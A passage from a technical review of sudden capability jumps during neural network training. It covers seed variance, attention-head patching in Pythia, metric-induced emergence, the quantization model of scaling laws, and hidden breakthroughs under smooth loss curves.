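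The two jumps resemble a staircase more than the mutual coupling that Jermyn and Shlegeris had in mind. The loss fell as soon as syntactic attention appeared, so the benefit of that attention did not depend on the grammatical skills that came later. These experiments did not test why syntactic attention itself appeared so suddenly.

Penalizing syntactic attention for a few thousand steps made it appear sooner and more strongly, while longer penalties delayed and weakened it and, when long enough, prevented the jump. Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between strategies. Under the penalty, the loss bends downwards at about step 6,000, well before the usual drop, which suggests that the model has learned another useful strategy that syntactic attention normally displaces. Ending the penalty in the middle of that early drop produced the worst models. So a component can appear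 late because the network is learning a competing one, as in the Domino effect, as well as because the components it depends on are missing.

The benefit of the short penalty was small and stopped being significant in longer runs. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation across seeds between the strength of a model's syntactic attention and its abilities, so comparing finished models would not have revealed the dependence found with the penalty.

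### The same skill in ten runs

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared many more runs in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of public language models, at sizes of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Each run has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

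Their copying task is a single prompt. It contains a string that ends in 9, followed by the same string without the 9, and the model passes if it rates 9 as the most likely next token. The other three tasks also come down to one next token:

- In-context repetition: complete "atten" with "tion" after the same two pieces have appeared earlier in the text.
- Pattern completion: give the next number in a numbered list.
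- Indirect object identification: in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", answer "Mary".

The point of emergence is the earliest step at which the correct token is the most likely one. Baherwani and colleagues looked for it by binary search, which needs only about eight of the 154 checkpoints. The researchers verified that models keep a skill once they acquire it, which binary search requires. Their estimate is the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passed and the one before it.

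Larger models acquired the skills earlier on average and in more of the runs. Within one size, the timing varied a great deal with the seed. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy, while others of the same size did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned to copy, although ten out of ten would not be very surprising even if the true success rate were only 75%.

The multi-component hypothesis can explain why the jump happens at widely different times across seeds. In the number problem with three parameters, doubling the starting size from 0.01 to 0.02 cuts the wait from 99 units to about 49. With two parameters, the same change only cuts it from 4.6 to 3.9. When three or more components are coupled, small random differences in the initial weights can therefore greatly change when the jump happens. But a single neuron with a weak signal is just as sensitive to its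 starting point, so the spread doesn't prove that components are coupled.

### Chance and model size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) had already shown in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first posted in 2025, that variation between seeds can affect a plot of skill against model size. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one of runs that could add the longer numbers and one of runs that did badly.

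The most common score jumped at a particular model size. The average score and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose more gradually, except for a sudden step from two layers to three, where the cluster of successful runs first appeared as depth increased. When width varied instead, the cluster first appeared at two heads per layer. Successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes.

Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 30% at one model size and 70% at the next. Someone who trains a single model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which would look as if the larger size had unlocked the skill. They have a 42% chance of seeing no change, and a 9% chance of seeing the larger model fail where the smaller one succeeded.

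The chance of success can also fall as models get larger. In a second task, Zhao and colleagues trained models to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested them on sequences of 60, using 250 seeds for each size. As the models became wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose. The fall came from a drop in the share of runs that succeeded, while average accuracy among successful runs improved throughout.

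Training a large language model from scratch dozens of times costs too much, so they took Qwen2.5, a public family of models, and randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer. For each mixture of news text and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they did this 80 times with the 0.5-billion-parameter version and trained each copy further on that mixture.

With 5% exam questions in the mix, most runs scored close to zero. With 10%, some runs scored near zero and the rest scored 25% or above. With more than 20%, every run scored in that upper range. Random guessing scores 25%, so the two groups differ mainly in whether the models give a valid answer letter. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around 25% or higher with 10% exam questions.

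The last task was to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so the question form of "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" starts with "Does". A model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb will start with "Doesn't" instead. The question examples in training fit both rules. On sentences that tell the rules apart, the scores of three-layer models trained on a fixed mixture formed a single cluster around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%.

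In all these tasks, the clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss instead of counting correct answers. They were also specific to the skill, since the language models' overall training loss had a smooth distribution across seeds, with a single peak.

These scores come from finished models, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens during training. Some failed runs, perhaps including the small Pythia models that never learned to copy, might be on a plateau that further training would end. But the six-layer models that scored 0% had learned a different rule that works well on ordinary test sentences, and it isn't clear that more training would change it. The Qwen runs started with nearly all the same weights, so they show how much chance matters in relearning a skill rather than in learning it for the first time.

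A jump in performance as model size increases can come from a gradual rise in the chance of success, whether or not coupled components cause the individual successes.

### Attention patterns from the next checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues used patching, which inserts activations from one checkpoint into another, to find out what had changed when a Pythia model acquired a skill. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that passed and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran it through the previous checkpoint, which failed, while replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one and keeping all the earlier checkpoint's weights. If S is the earlier pattern, S′ the later one, and V the value vectors that the earlier checkpoint computes, the head's output changes from SV to S′V.

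Individual heads from the later checkpoint were patched into the earlier one and ranked by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. The best ones were then patched together. With up to 16 heads patched, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the difference in probability and could solve the task. Patching fewer heads recovered less. For copying, the selected heads included one that attends to the previous token and one that finds the token to copy, which together form an induction circuit. For indirect object identification, one of the heads had moved most of its attention from "John" to "Mary".

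The patch changed only where the heads read from, so the other parts of the network must have been able to use the right information before the network attended to it. This suggests that the attention patterns were the last part to develop, at least within the final 1,000 steps or so before the skill appeared. The experiment patched only the immediately preceding checkpoint, so it doesn't show how much earlier the other parts were ready.

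Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they then used to show the recovery, which makes a good result more likely. For the copying skill, they checked this by comparing the heads selected for different prompts in the 410-million-parameter models. On average, two prompts shared about 6 of their 16 heads, compared with between one and two expected by chance. The overlap ranged from 10 heads with one seed to 2 with another. The same skill also appeared at different steps for different prompts, so they used single prompts for most of the work. A jump on one prompt may therefore be sharper than the improvement across the whole task.

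In early checkpoints, many of the heads with the largest effects were attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the prompt contains. Baherwani and colleagues excluded a head if its attention to the first token had increased from every position. This made the remaining patterns easier to interpret, but the 16 heads were therefore not always the ones with the largest effects.

Several heads may be needed even if their effects only add, so this need is not direct evidence of coupling. For example, if the log-odds of the correct token in a two-way choice start at −4 and eight heads each add 1, the first head raises the token's probability from 1.8% to 4.7%, and all eight together raise it to 98%. Each head looks nearly useless alone, although none depends on another. One could test for coupling by patching two heads separately and together, and checking whether the joint effect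 on the log-odds is larger than the sum of the separate effects. There is good reason to expect this for a previous-token head and a copying head, because the copying head uses the previous-token head's output. The case is weaker for the rest of the 16 heads.

### Longer contexts and longer plateaus

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built two tasks in which they knew the right one.

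In the first task, which Baherwani and colleagues call the linear map, the model reads 16 random bits and outputs 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, whose positions stay fixed throughout training. A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the task in jumps, and each drop in the total loss came when the model learned one of the outputs. In the case they examined most closely, two heads narrowed their attention at the same time and together covered the positions that determine the output. Different seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times.

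They then varied the number of input bits and how many of them mattered for each output. With 8 input bits, the model could learn any version of the task. With 16, it had trouble when about half of the bits mattered. With 32, it almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

The second task uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change step by step. A lookup table determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The main experiments used four colours, 256 possible tables and 16 successive rows in each sequence. The model had to infer from the earlier rows which table was in use. The attention pattern itself is simple, since the model only has to attend to three neighbouring cells in the previous row.

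Baherwani and colleagues considered the plateau over when the loss first fell below 1.3. Guessing among four colours gives a loss of 1.39, so falling below 1.3 marks the first progress. The plateau lengthened by a roughly constant factor each time the row length doubled. With 512 cells per row, or 8,192 tokens per sequence, no model made progress in 10,000 steps.

Raising the attention scores at the correct positions shrank the plateau to about 100 steps, whatever the row length. The same kind of bias, adapted from Gopalani and Hu, also made learning the linear map smooth and fast. With 16 input bits, 8 of which mattered for each output, an ordinary model had made almost no progress after 10,000 steps, while the model with the bias learned the map in under 1,000.

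In most runs, changing the number of lookup tables, the number of colours or the number of times the table was applied per row had little effect on the length of the plateau. Those changes make the computation harder without lengthening the text the model has to search. Adding rows at first shortened the plateau, because it gave the model more evidence about which table was in use, but adding further rows lengthened it.

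### Is the bottleneck coupling or search?

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that learning sparse attention patterns is the main obstacle to these skills. This could be because of coupling, where a head gets little gradient to improve its attention if the later layers cannot yet use what it would read. It could also be a search problem, where the later layers can already use the right information but very few attention patterns provide it, and an almost correct pattern is hardly better than a wrong one. Biasing attention towards the answer solves both problems, so we can't tell from the plateau's disappearance which one caused it.

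Several results from the linear map support the search explanation. There are 70 ways to choose 4 bits out of 8, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32, and the task became harder as these numbers grew. With more possible patterns, a weak signal is less likely to single out the right one, even though gradient descent doesn't try them one by one.

The model could learn the version in which every bit matters, even though this is the longest parity and would be the hardest if difficulty depended only on the number of bits. This is probably because attention starts out spread almost evenly and so already covers all the bits, leaving the model to learn only whether their sum is odd or even.

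More heads also helped on both tasks. On the linear map, even a model with 128 heads of dimension 1 learned quickly. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, so more heads give more chances of finding it. MLP-Mixer, a network that learns a fixed way of combining positions instead of computing attention, learned the linear map about ten times as fast as a transformer. It did worse on cellular automata, where it probably had to learn the same local pattern separately at every position.

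Coupling can also explain some of these facts. In the equations of Zucchet and colleagues, the plateau grows with sequence length even though the components reinforce each other exactly as Jermyn and Shlegeris described. Extra heads would help with coupling too, because it would be more likely that one starts with a favourable combination of weights.

One could test whether coupling or search causes the plateau by supplying finished later layers and letting the model learn only the attention. The plateau should disappear if coupling is the cause and remain if search is. Existing results are mixed. Gopalani and Hu found that supplying a finished feed-forward layer did not remove the plateau in their adding task, though that layer may not have suited the new attention layer. In the Omniglot experiments, the matching step was learned almost smoothly once everything else was in place, but its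 head had only two labels to choose between. Perhaps coupling matters most when there are few positions to choose from and search becomes the main cause as the context grows, but no experiment has varied the two separately.

The distinction also depends partly on how the task is described. A partly solved parity is no better than a guess, so one can call each position a component and describe the search as a coupled problem. This makes counterexamples to the hypothesis harder to find, but it also makes the hypothesis less informative. Context length is more useful than a count of components for predicting how long a plateau lasts in these tasks.

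Training on artificial data first can also help. Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on nested brackets or cellular automata before training them on text. In-context repetition tended to appear earlier than in models trained only on text, but pattern completion did not consistently appear earlier. This is weak evidence at best, because there were only four seeds and the runs differed widely.

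### Larger models and the spacing of checkpoints

Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. A skill that is missing at one checkpoint and present at the next may have taken ten steps to appear or nearly a thousand. In Gopalani and Hu's adding task, the hidden improvement in attention took about 100 steps. Hidden progress of that length would fall entirely between two Pythia checkpoints, though a much larger model will not learn on the same timescale. Researchers who train their own models can measure more often. Baherwani and colleagues tested for the skills every ten steps in the experiment with artificial data.

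Their Pythia models all have fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills are elementary. Researchers have begun to study larger public models, mostly OLMo-2, whose developers also release mid-training checkpoints. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counts retrieval heads, which find and copy relevant information from a long text, at 45 checkpoints of one OLMo-2 run. The count stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold, to between 300 and 449. The rise came far later than the induction jump, so sudden changes in attention are not confined to the start of training.

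This result comes from a single run, though, and the study cautions that the abruptness may depend on that run's optimiser, data mixture or learning-rate schedule. The count also depends on the threshold for classifying a head as a retrieval head, and it could rise abruptly if many gradually improving heads crossed that threshold at about the same time.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on prompts in which labels either recur or appear only once. Both models could copy a recurring label at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 billion and 42 billion tokens respectively. The smaller model took much longer to learn not to give a label that had appeared only once. It still gave such a label on 60% of prompts after 315 billion tokens, and on 13% after 839 billion. The larger model did so on 17% of prompts at its first tested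 checkpoint.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, copying worked long before holding back did and was useful on its own, so these parts of the circuit did not have to appear together. The checkpoints cannot show whether either part arrived suddenly, because the smaller model changed somewhere in a gap of 250,000 steps and the first checkpoints come well after the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

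The choice of model can also limit a comparison. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model did no better than chance on the label task at any of six checkpoints, so its results don't show the order in which the parts develop. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by using one fixed induction test on Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE models of about a billion parameters to examine whether the timing holds across architectures and training texts. The comparison still depends on which early checkpoints the developers kept.

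## How measurement creates or hides sudden jumps

Baherwani and colleagues counted each Pythia skill as present or absent at a checkpoint, so a skill could seem to appear suddenly even if the correct token's probability had been rising slowly. Averaging a score over many skills can instead hide a sudden jump in one of them.

### How an all-or-nothing score creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps with model size come from the score. Their argument has four premises:

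1. The loss per token falls smoothly as models grow.
2. The probability p of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. The test gives credit only if all L tokens of an answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the score is p^L.
4. The test has too few questions to distinguish a very low score from zero, and there are few large models to test.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens.

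| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right | Chance of no correct answers in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 | 55% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.028 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 | Almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | Almost 0% |

As per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average number of wrong tokens in a ten-token answer falls steadily from five to one, but the exact-match score rises from 0.001 to 0.35. A model at 0.5 would probably get every question wrong on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability.

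Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the third premise is not strictly true, since errors within an answer are related. They use it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this argument on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. The improvement looked steady when the same outputs were scored by the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct them. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer. This matches the prediction that a model with probability p of getting each token right will get all L tokens right with probability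 p^L. Four sizes are too few to show how accuracy changes between them, but the rescoring shows that the original jump depended on the score.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scores: exact string match, which requires every token to be right, and multiple choice grade, which is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use these two scores. In a more direct test on LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps under multiple choice grade disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

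Researchers have also created jumps on purpose by changing how they measure performance. In small networks that compress and reconstruct images, error fell steadily as network size increased. When the researchers instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the steady improvement appeared as a sudden gain.

A cutoff produces a sudden jump in the average score only if the model's probability for the correct option passes the cutoff at about the same model size on many questions. If that size differs from question to question, the average rises gradually.

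### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't rule out real emergent abilities, and later work reports jumps that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, another set of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only when the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. The paper proposes defining an emergent ability by the loss at which it appears instead of by model size. A bend in a plot of score against loss may still be gradual in time, because loss falls more and more slowly during training and a small drop can take a long stretch of the run.

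The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps in BIG-Bench. Their emergence score divides the total improvement by the median step between models. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. This is below the threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also argues that several tasks, including modular arithmetic and a test on the periodic table, still show discontinuities under other metrics.

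*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous jumps within single training runs in several measures, including word length and the distance between probability distributions. These measures describe the same model, so they would often move together and shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Across repeated runs, Zhao and colleagues found that seeds still formed clusters under a continuous score. They used the highest loss on any token in the answer, which closely tracks an all-or-nothing test but has no cutoff. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which of the remaining ones reflect a change in a model's internal mechanism.

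Jermyn and Shlegeris set out to explain plateaus in the loss itself, like the one in Singh and colleagues' Omniglot transformers. The loss is continuous, so an all-or-nothing score cannot have caused these plateaus.

A continuous score can also make a coupled process look steady. In the two-parameter number problem, the product m follows a logistic curve, so log(m/(1 − m)) rises in a straight line. A plot of this quantity would show constant progress, even though coupling slows both parameters at the start. A suitable vertical scale can straighten any rising curve, so a score that makes progress look smooth does not rule out a sudden change.

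We therefore need to choose a score on grounds other than the shape of the curve it produces. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that what a score means for mastery of the task also matters. A sum with one wrong digit is a wrong answer, so someone who relies on the model for arithmetic may care most about the all-or-nothing score, even though the number of wrong digits is more useful for tracking the model's progress.

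### Multiplying in the test and multiplying in the network

The formula p^L and the number problem from 2022 are both products, and in both a score can stay near zero and then suddenly climb. With p^L, the network may learn each skill smoothly and independently, and the test multiplies the results. In the number problem, the network itself multiplies its components, so each one has a weak gradient while the others are wrong.

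Suppose a network learns three skills independently, each following the smooth curve 1 − e^(−t), and the test score is their product. The score reaches 0.5 after 1.6 units of time, and each skill is already at 0.55 halfway through that time. In the number problem with three parameters starting at 0.01, the product takes 99 units to reach 0.5, and each parameter is only at 0.02 halfway through.

Measuring each skill separately is therefore a good start. If every skill improves smoothly and only their product jumps, the jump comes from the test. If the skills themselves jump, they might be coupled, or each could have its own plateau, like the single neuron with a weak signal.

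To tell whether the components are multiplied only in the test or in the network, one has to supply all but one of them from the start and see whether the network learns the remaining one differently. If the multiplication happens only in the test, the score will rise sooner, but the learning curve for the remaining component will stay the same. If it happens in the network, the remaining component will be learned faster, and its plateau may disappear. Singh and colleagues observed the second result when they supplied the match operation and the learning curve for copying became smooth.

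### Drawing a small blue triangle

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied a jump that could come from either product. They trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images covered four of the eight combinations: a large red circle and the three figures that differ from it in only one property. A small blue triangle differs from each of these four in at least two properties.

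Okawa and colleagues used three classifiers to estimate the probability that an image had the right shape, colour and size. They defined accuracy as the product of these probabilities, so the skills combined multiplicatively by definition.

The model drew rough shapes and sizes by about the fourth pass through the training data. It learned to use blue in combinations one step from the training images at around the 20th pass, and for the small blue triangle at around the 40th. Accuracy on the small blue triangle then rose suddenly. A score that added the probabilities of getting shape, size and color right rose more smoothly. Okawa and colleagues call this smoother progress deceptive because the model cannot draw the requested figure until all three properties are right.

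The separate curves show that colour was the bottleneck. If shape and size are each at 0.95 and colour is at 0.1, the product is 0.09. Raising colour to 0.9 raises the product to 0.81. With the other two skills nearly complete, the product closely follows the colour curve. Multiplication explains why the score stayed low until colour improved, but not why the model learned to use blue so late.

Okawa and colleagues note that most training images were red and that the model was biased towards that colour. Coupling could also have contributed to the delay in learning blue, if following the colour instruction helped little until the model could handle shape and size. To test this, one could supply the internal signals for shape and size from the start. If the model still didn't learn blue until the 40th pass, coupling with those properties would not explain the delay. If it learned blue sooner,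 the skills must interact during training, though perhaps by competing, as in the Domino effect, rather than by multiplying.

Their own toy model assumes that the skills do not interact. Each of n skills has the same probability p of being learned at each step, so the chance of having all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.01, the chance of having every skill reaches one half after about 69 steps for one skill, 269 for ten and 495 for a hundred. The wait grows only logarithmically with the number of skills, whereas in the number problem, going from two parameters to four made the wait about a thousand times longer. In the toy model, a composite ability can therefore appear suddenly without any coupling in the network.

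Okawa and colleagues found a partly similar pattern in photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties. They again multiplied the accuracies. Combinations further from the training data were generally learned later, with one exception that they attribute to a gender imbalance in the images.

### How many jumps make a smooth curve

Averaging can hide real jumps. Suppose a network learns 1,000 equally important skills at random times over 100,000 steps, and each skill goes from absent to complete in 100 steps. On average, only one skill is improving at any moment, and completing it changes the overall score by a thousandth. The overall score looks like a straight line on an ordinary plot, although each skill is flat for at least 99.9% of the run.

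*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain scaling laws, the regular power-law decreases in loss as models get larger or train for longer. It assumes that prediction depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta. In this model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first. The frequencies at which quanta are needed follow a power law.

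Let p_k be the frequency of skill k, with

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive number. Rare skills give a weaker average gradient, so suppose the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency:

t_k ∝ 1/p_k ∝ k^(α+1)

By time t, the network has learned the first n skills, where n ∝ t^(1/(α+1)). If every missing skill costs the same amount of loss each time it is needed, the remaining loss is proportional to the total frequency of the missing skills:

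Σ_(k>n) k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α / α ∝ t^(−α/(α+1))

When α = 1, skill k has a frequency proportional to 1/k² and takes k² units of time to learn, so the network has learned √t skills by time t. The remaining loss falls as 1/√t. Training a hundred times longer gives ten times as many skills and about a tenth of the remaining loss.

| Time | Skills learned | Remaining loss, as a share of the initial excess | Share of the remaining loss that the next skill removes |
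|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

The first few skills cause visible drops in the loss. Later skills cause equally sudden drops in this model, but each removes a smaller share of the remaining loss.

The derivation also works for model size. If every skill needs the same number of parameters, a model with N parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to N, and the remaining loss falls as N^−α. For a limited dataset, Michaud and colleagues assume the network needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, which gives the same exponent as training time. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends this to repeated training on the same text. Further passes add no new rare skills, so the amount of unique text limits how many skills a larger model can gain.

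### Testing the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on 500 sparse parity tasks, each depending on its own three bits out of 100. Extra input bits indicated which task to solve, and the task frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each task had a plateau and then a drop, while the average loss fell smoothly. Parity produces a plateau even when a network learns it alone, so this experiment shows that many jumps can add up to a power law but doesn't show that ordinary text contains such tasks.

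Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of Pythia models of seven sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens, the loss dropped mainly between two neighbouring sizes. For most, it improved at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta, much as many genes can influence one trait.

This interpretation makes the model hard to test. A sharp drop in loss is attributed to learning one quantum and a gradual decline to learning several, but we would also expect a gradual decline if the skills were not discrete. The sharp examples are weak evidence too, because Michaud and colleagues picked them from a very large number of tokens, and chance differences between networks can produce apparent jumps as size increases.

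The quantization model's assumption about learning time is also a problem. Liu and colleagues report that the model often predicts the scaling exponent for model size well but usually predicts too slow an improvement with training time. In their Domino model, the network learns skills one after another at roughly equal intervals, so the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training time t. With α = 1, the remaining loss then falls as 1/t, compared with 1/√t in the quantization model. Liu and colleagues think this agrees better with published results, but they do not claim that it fully describes scaling. Both models fail when skill frequencies fall only as 1/k, where they predict an exponent of zero for model size.

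### A solvable model with a product for each skill

Michaud and colleagues assumed that each skill appears abruptly. Nam and colleagues derive the S-curves from gradient descent by representing each skill as a two-component problem. The output of their model is

f = Σ_k a_k b_k g_k

where g_k is a ready-made function that solves task k. The model only has to learn the two numbers a_k and b_k, whose product should reach a fixed target. No two tasks are ever active on the same input, so the products evolve separately. Each follows the logistic curve of the two-number problem, with time multiplied by the frequency of the skill.

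A skill that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as long to start rising and then rises ten times more slowly. This matches the learning time that Michaud and colleagues assumed, and it makes the total loss curve even smoother because the rises overlap. For example, if α = 1 and every product starts at a millionth of its target, about 16 skills pass their own halfway points while the 100th skill goes from 10% to 90%.

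A real network also has to learn which bits matter. Nam and colleagues accounted for this with one constant, which slows learning by a factor of 22. They fitted it to a two-layer network trained on a single parity task. Without further fitting, the model predicted roughly when a network with five tasks would learn each one. Given the task frequencies in that experiment, the fifth task should take about 13 times as long to learn as the first. In a small transformer, the time at which each skill began to appear also scaled as the predicted power of the skill's rank.

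The networks took longer than the model to finish learning each skill. Nam and colleagues attribute this to multiple neurons learning the same skill, each with its own S-curve and some more slowly than others. Averaging can therefore smooth the curve for a single skill as well as the curve for total loss. The model also leaves out interactions between skills, so it cannot describe a staircase, in which learning one skill helps the network learn another.

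### What a smooth total leaves open

The power law would also appear if no skill had an S-curve. Suppose each skill's loss decays exponentially from the first step, at a rate proportional to its frequency. The remaining loss is then proportional to

Σ_k p_k e^(−c·p_k·t)

where c is a constant. Skills with p_k much larger than 1/t have almost disappeared from this sum, while much rarer ones have barely changed. The boundary lies at k ∝ t^(1/(α+1)), as before, so the total again falls as t^(−α/(α+1)). A smooth power law is therefore compatible with sudden skills and with gradual ones.

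A smooth total loss curve limits how much a common skill can suddenly improve. If the total loss falls by 0.01 nats between two checkpoints, a skill that affects one token in ten cannot have lowered the loss on those tokens by more than 0.1 nats on average, unless the loss rose elsewhere. But a skill that affects one token in 100,000 could lower the loss on those tokens by 5 nats, enough to raise a probability from below 1% to near certainty, while lowering the total loss by only 0.00005 nats.

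The same problem arises when comparing models of different sizes. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 regression tasks. The total loss fell predictably with width, but the narrower networks failed on rare tasks even with up to ten times as much training. These networks briefly learned a rare task when examples of it appeared, then lost it as training on common tasks resumed. Huang and colleagues also added new tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. Smaller models can therefore lack an ability because tasks compete for limited capacity, whether or not the ability depends on coupled components.

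### Finding jumps under a smooth loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for hidden jumps without choosing the skills in advance. Their method, POLCA, separates the total loss into the loss on each token. Because one token can depend on several skills, it also divides each token's loss according to the direction in which the network's parameters moved.

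At intervals during training, they found the directions in which the loss curved most sharply and kept those not already covered by earlier choices. Between two checkpoints, the part of a token's loss change that belongs to a direction b is approximately

(slope of the token's loss along b) × (distance the parameters moved along b)

plus a correction for curvature. If the slope is −2 and the parameters move by 0.05, this direction lowers the token's loss by about 0.1. Adding these changes over time gives one curve for each token and direction. A clustering algorithm then grouped tokens with similar curves, after Kangaslahti and colleagues had removed directions in which the average loss rose.

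One test used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of each digit in the answer, but not whether the digit required a carry. Only 51% of tokens in the best group required one, compared with 97% in the best group from POLCA. Part of this gain may come from having more groups to choose from, since POLCA makes a separate set for each direction.

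The average loss had flattened by step 1,000. Among the POLCA groups, 35.5% had their strongest acceleration after that point, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues call these late accelerations hidden breakthroughs. They date each acceleration with the formula Chen and colleagues used for BERT, so the 35.5% includes late changes whether or not they were sudden.

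They also trained a transformer with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its loss dropped suddenly along one direction. Along another direction, the loss for noun phrases that rename the preceding noun moved opposite to the loss for similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The ordinary loss curves showed no jumps after the earliest part of training.

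A sudden change along one direction need not mean a sudden gain in ability, because the model's predictions depend on all directions together. The change could also come from curves in the path that training takes, just as someone walking around a circle at a constant speed moves north quickly on one part of the circle and hardly at all on another. A more direct test of whether movement along the carry direction produced the skill would be to undo that movement and check whether the network then fails mainly on sums with carries.

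Larger models would require frequent checkpoints and a way to choose directions that takes less computation than calculating the curvature. Based on their tests with the addition network, Kangaslahti and colleagues expect other directions to work nearly as well.

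## Attempts to predict a jump before it happens

Most of the hidden progress described so far was found only after training had finished. Predicting a jump requires saying, during the plateau, when the score will rise. The components may form long before the network's behaviour changes, and the behaviour may change long before a test detects it. A forecast has to use the first of these delays, because the second depends mostly on the test.

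A flat score gives little indication of how long the plateau will last. In the number problem with three parameters that start at 0.01, the product is 0.000001 when no parameter is in place, 0.0001 when one is, and 0.01 when two are. A 50-question test would most likely give a score of zero in all three cases, but the remaining waits are 99, 4.6 and 0.7 units of time. One has to look at the components to tell these cases apart.

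### Progress measures for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the first worked example of progress measures based on understanding a network's algorithm. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data.

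The finished network adds by rotation. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is a frequency. The score is highest when c is the correct answer. A single frequency can't separate the answers well. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer's 1. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five have equal weight, the same wrong answer gets about 1.4 in total and the correct one gets 5.

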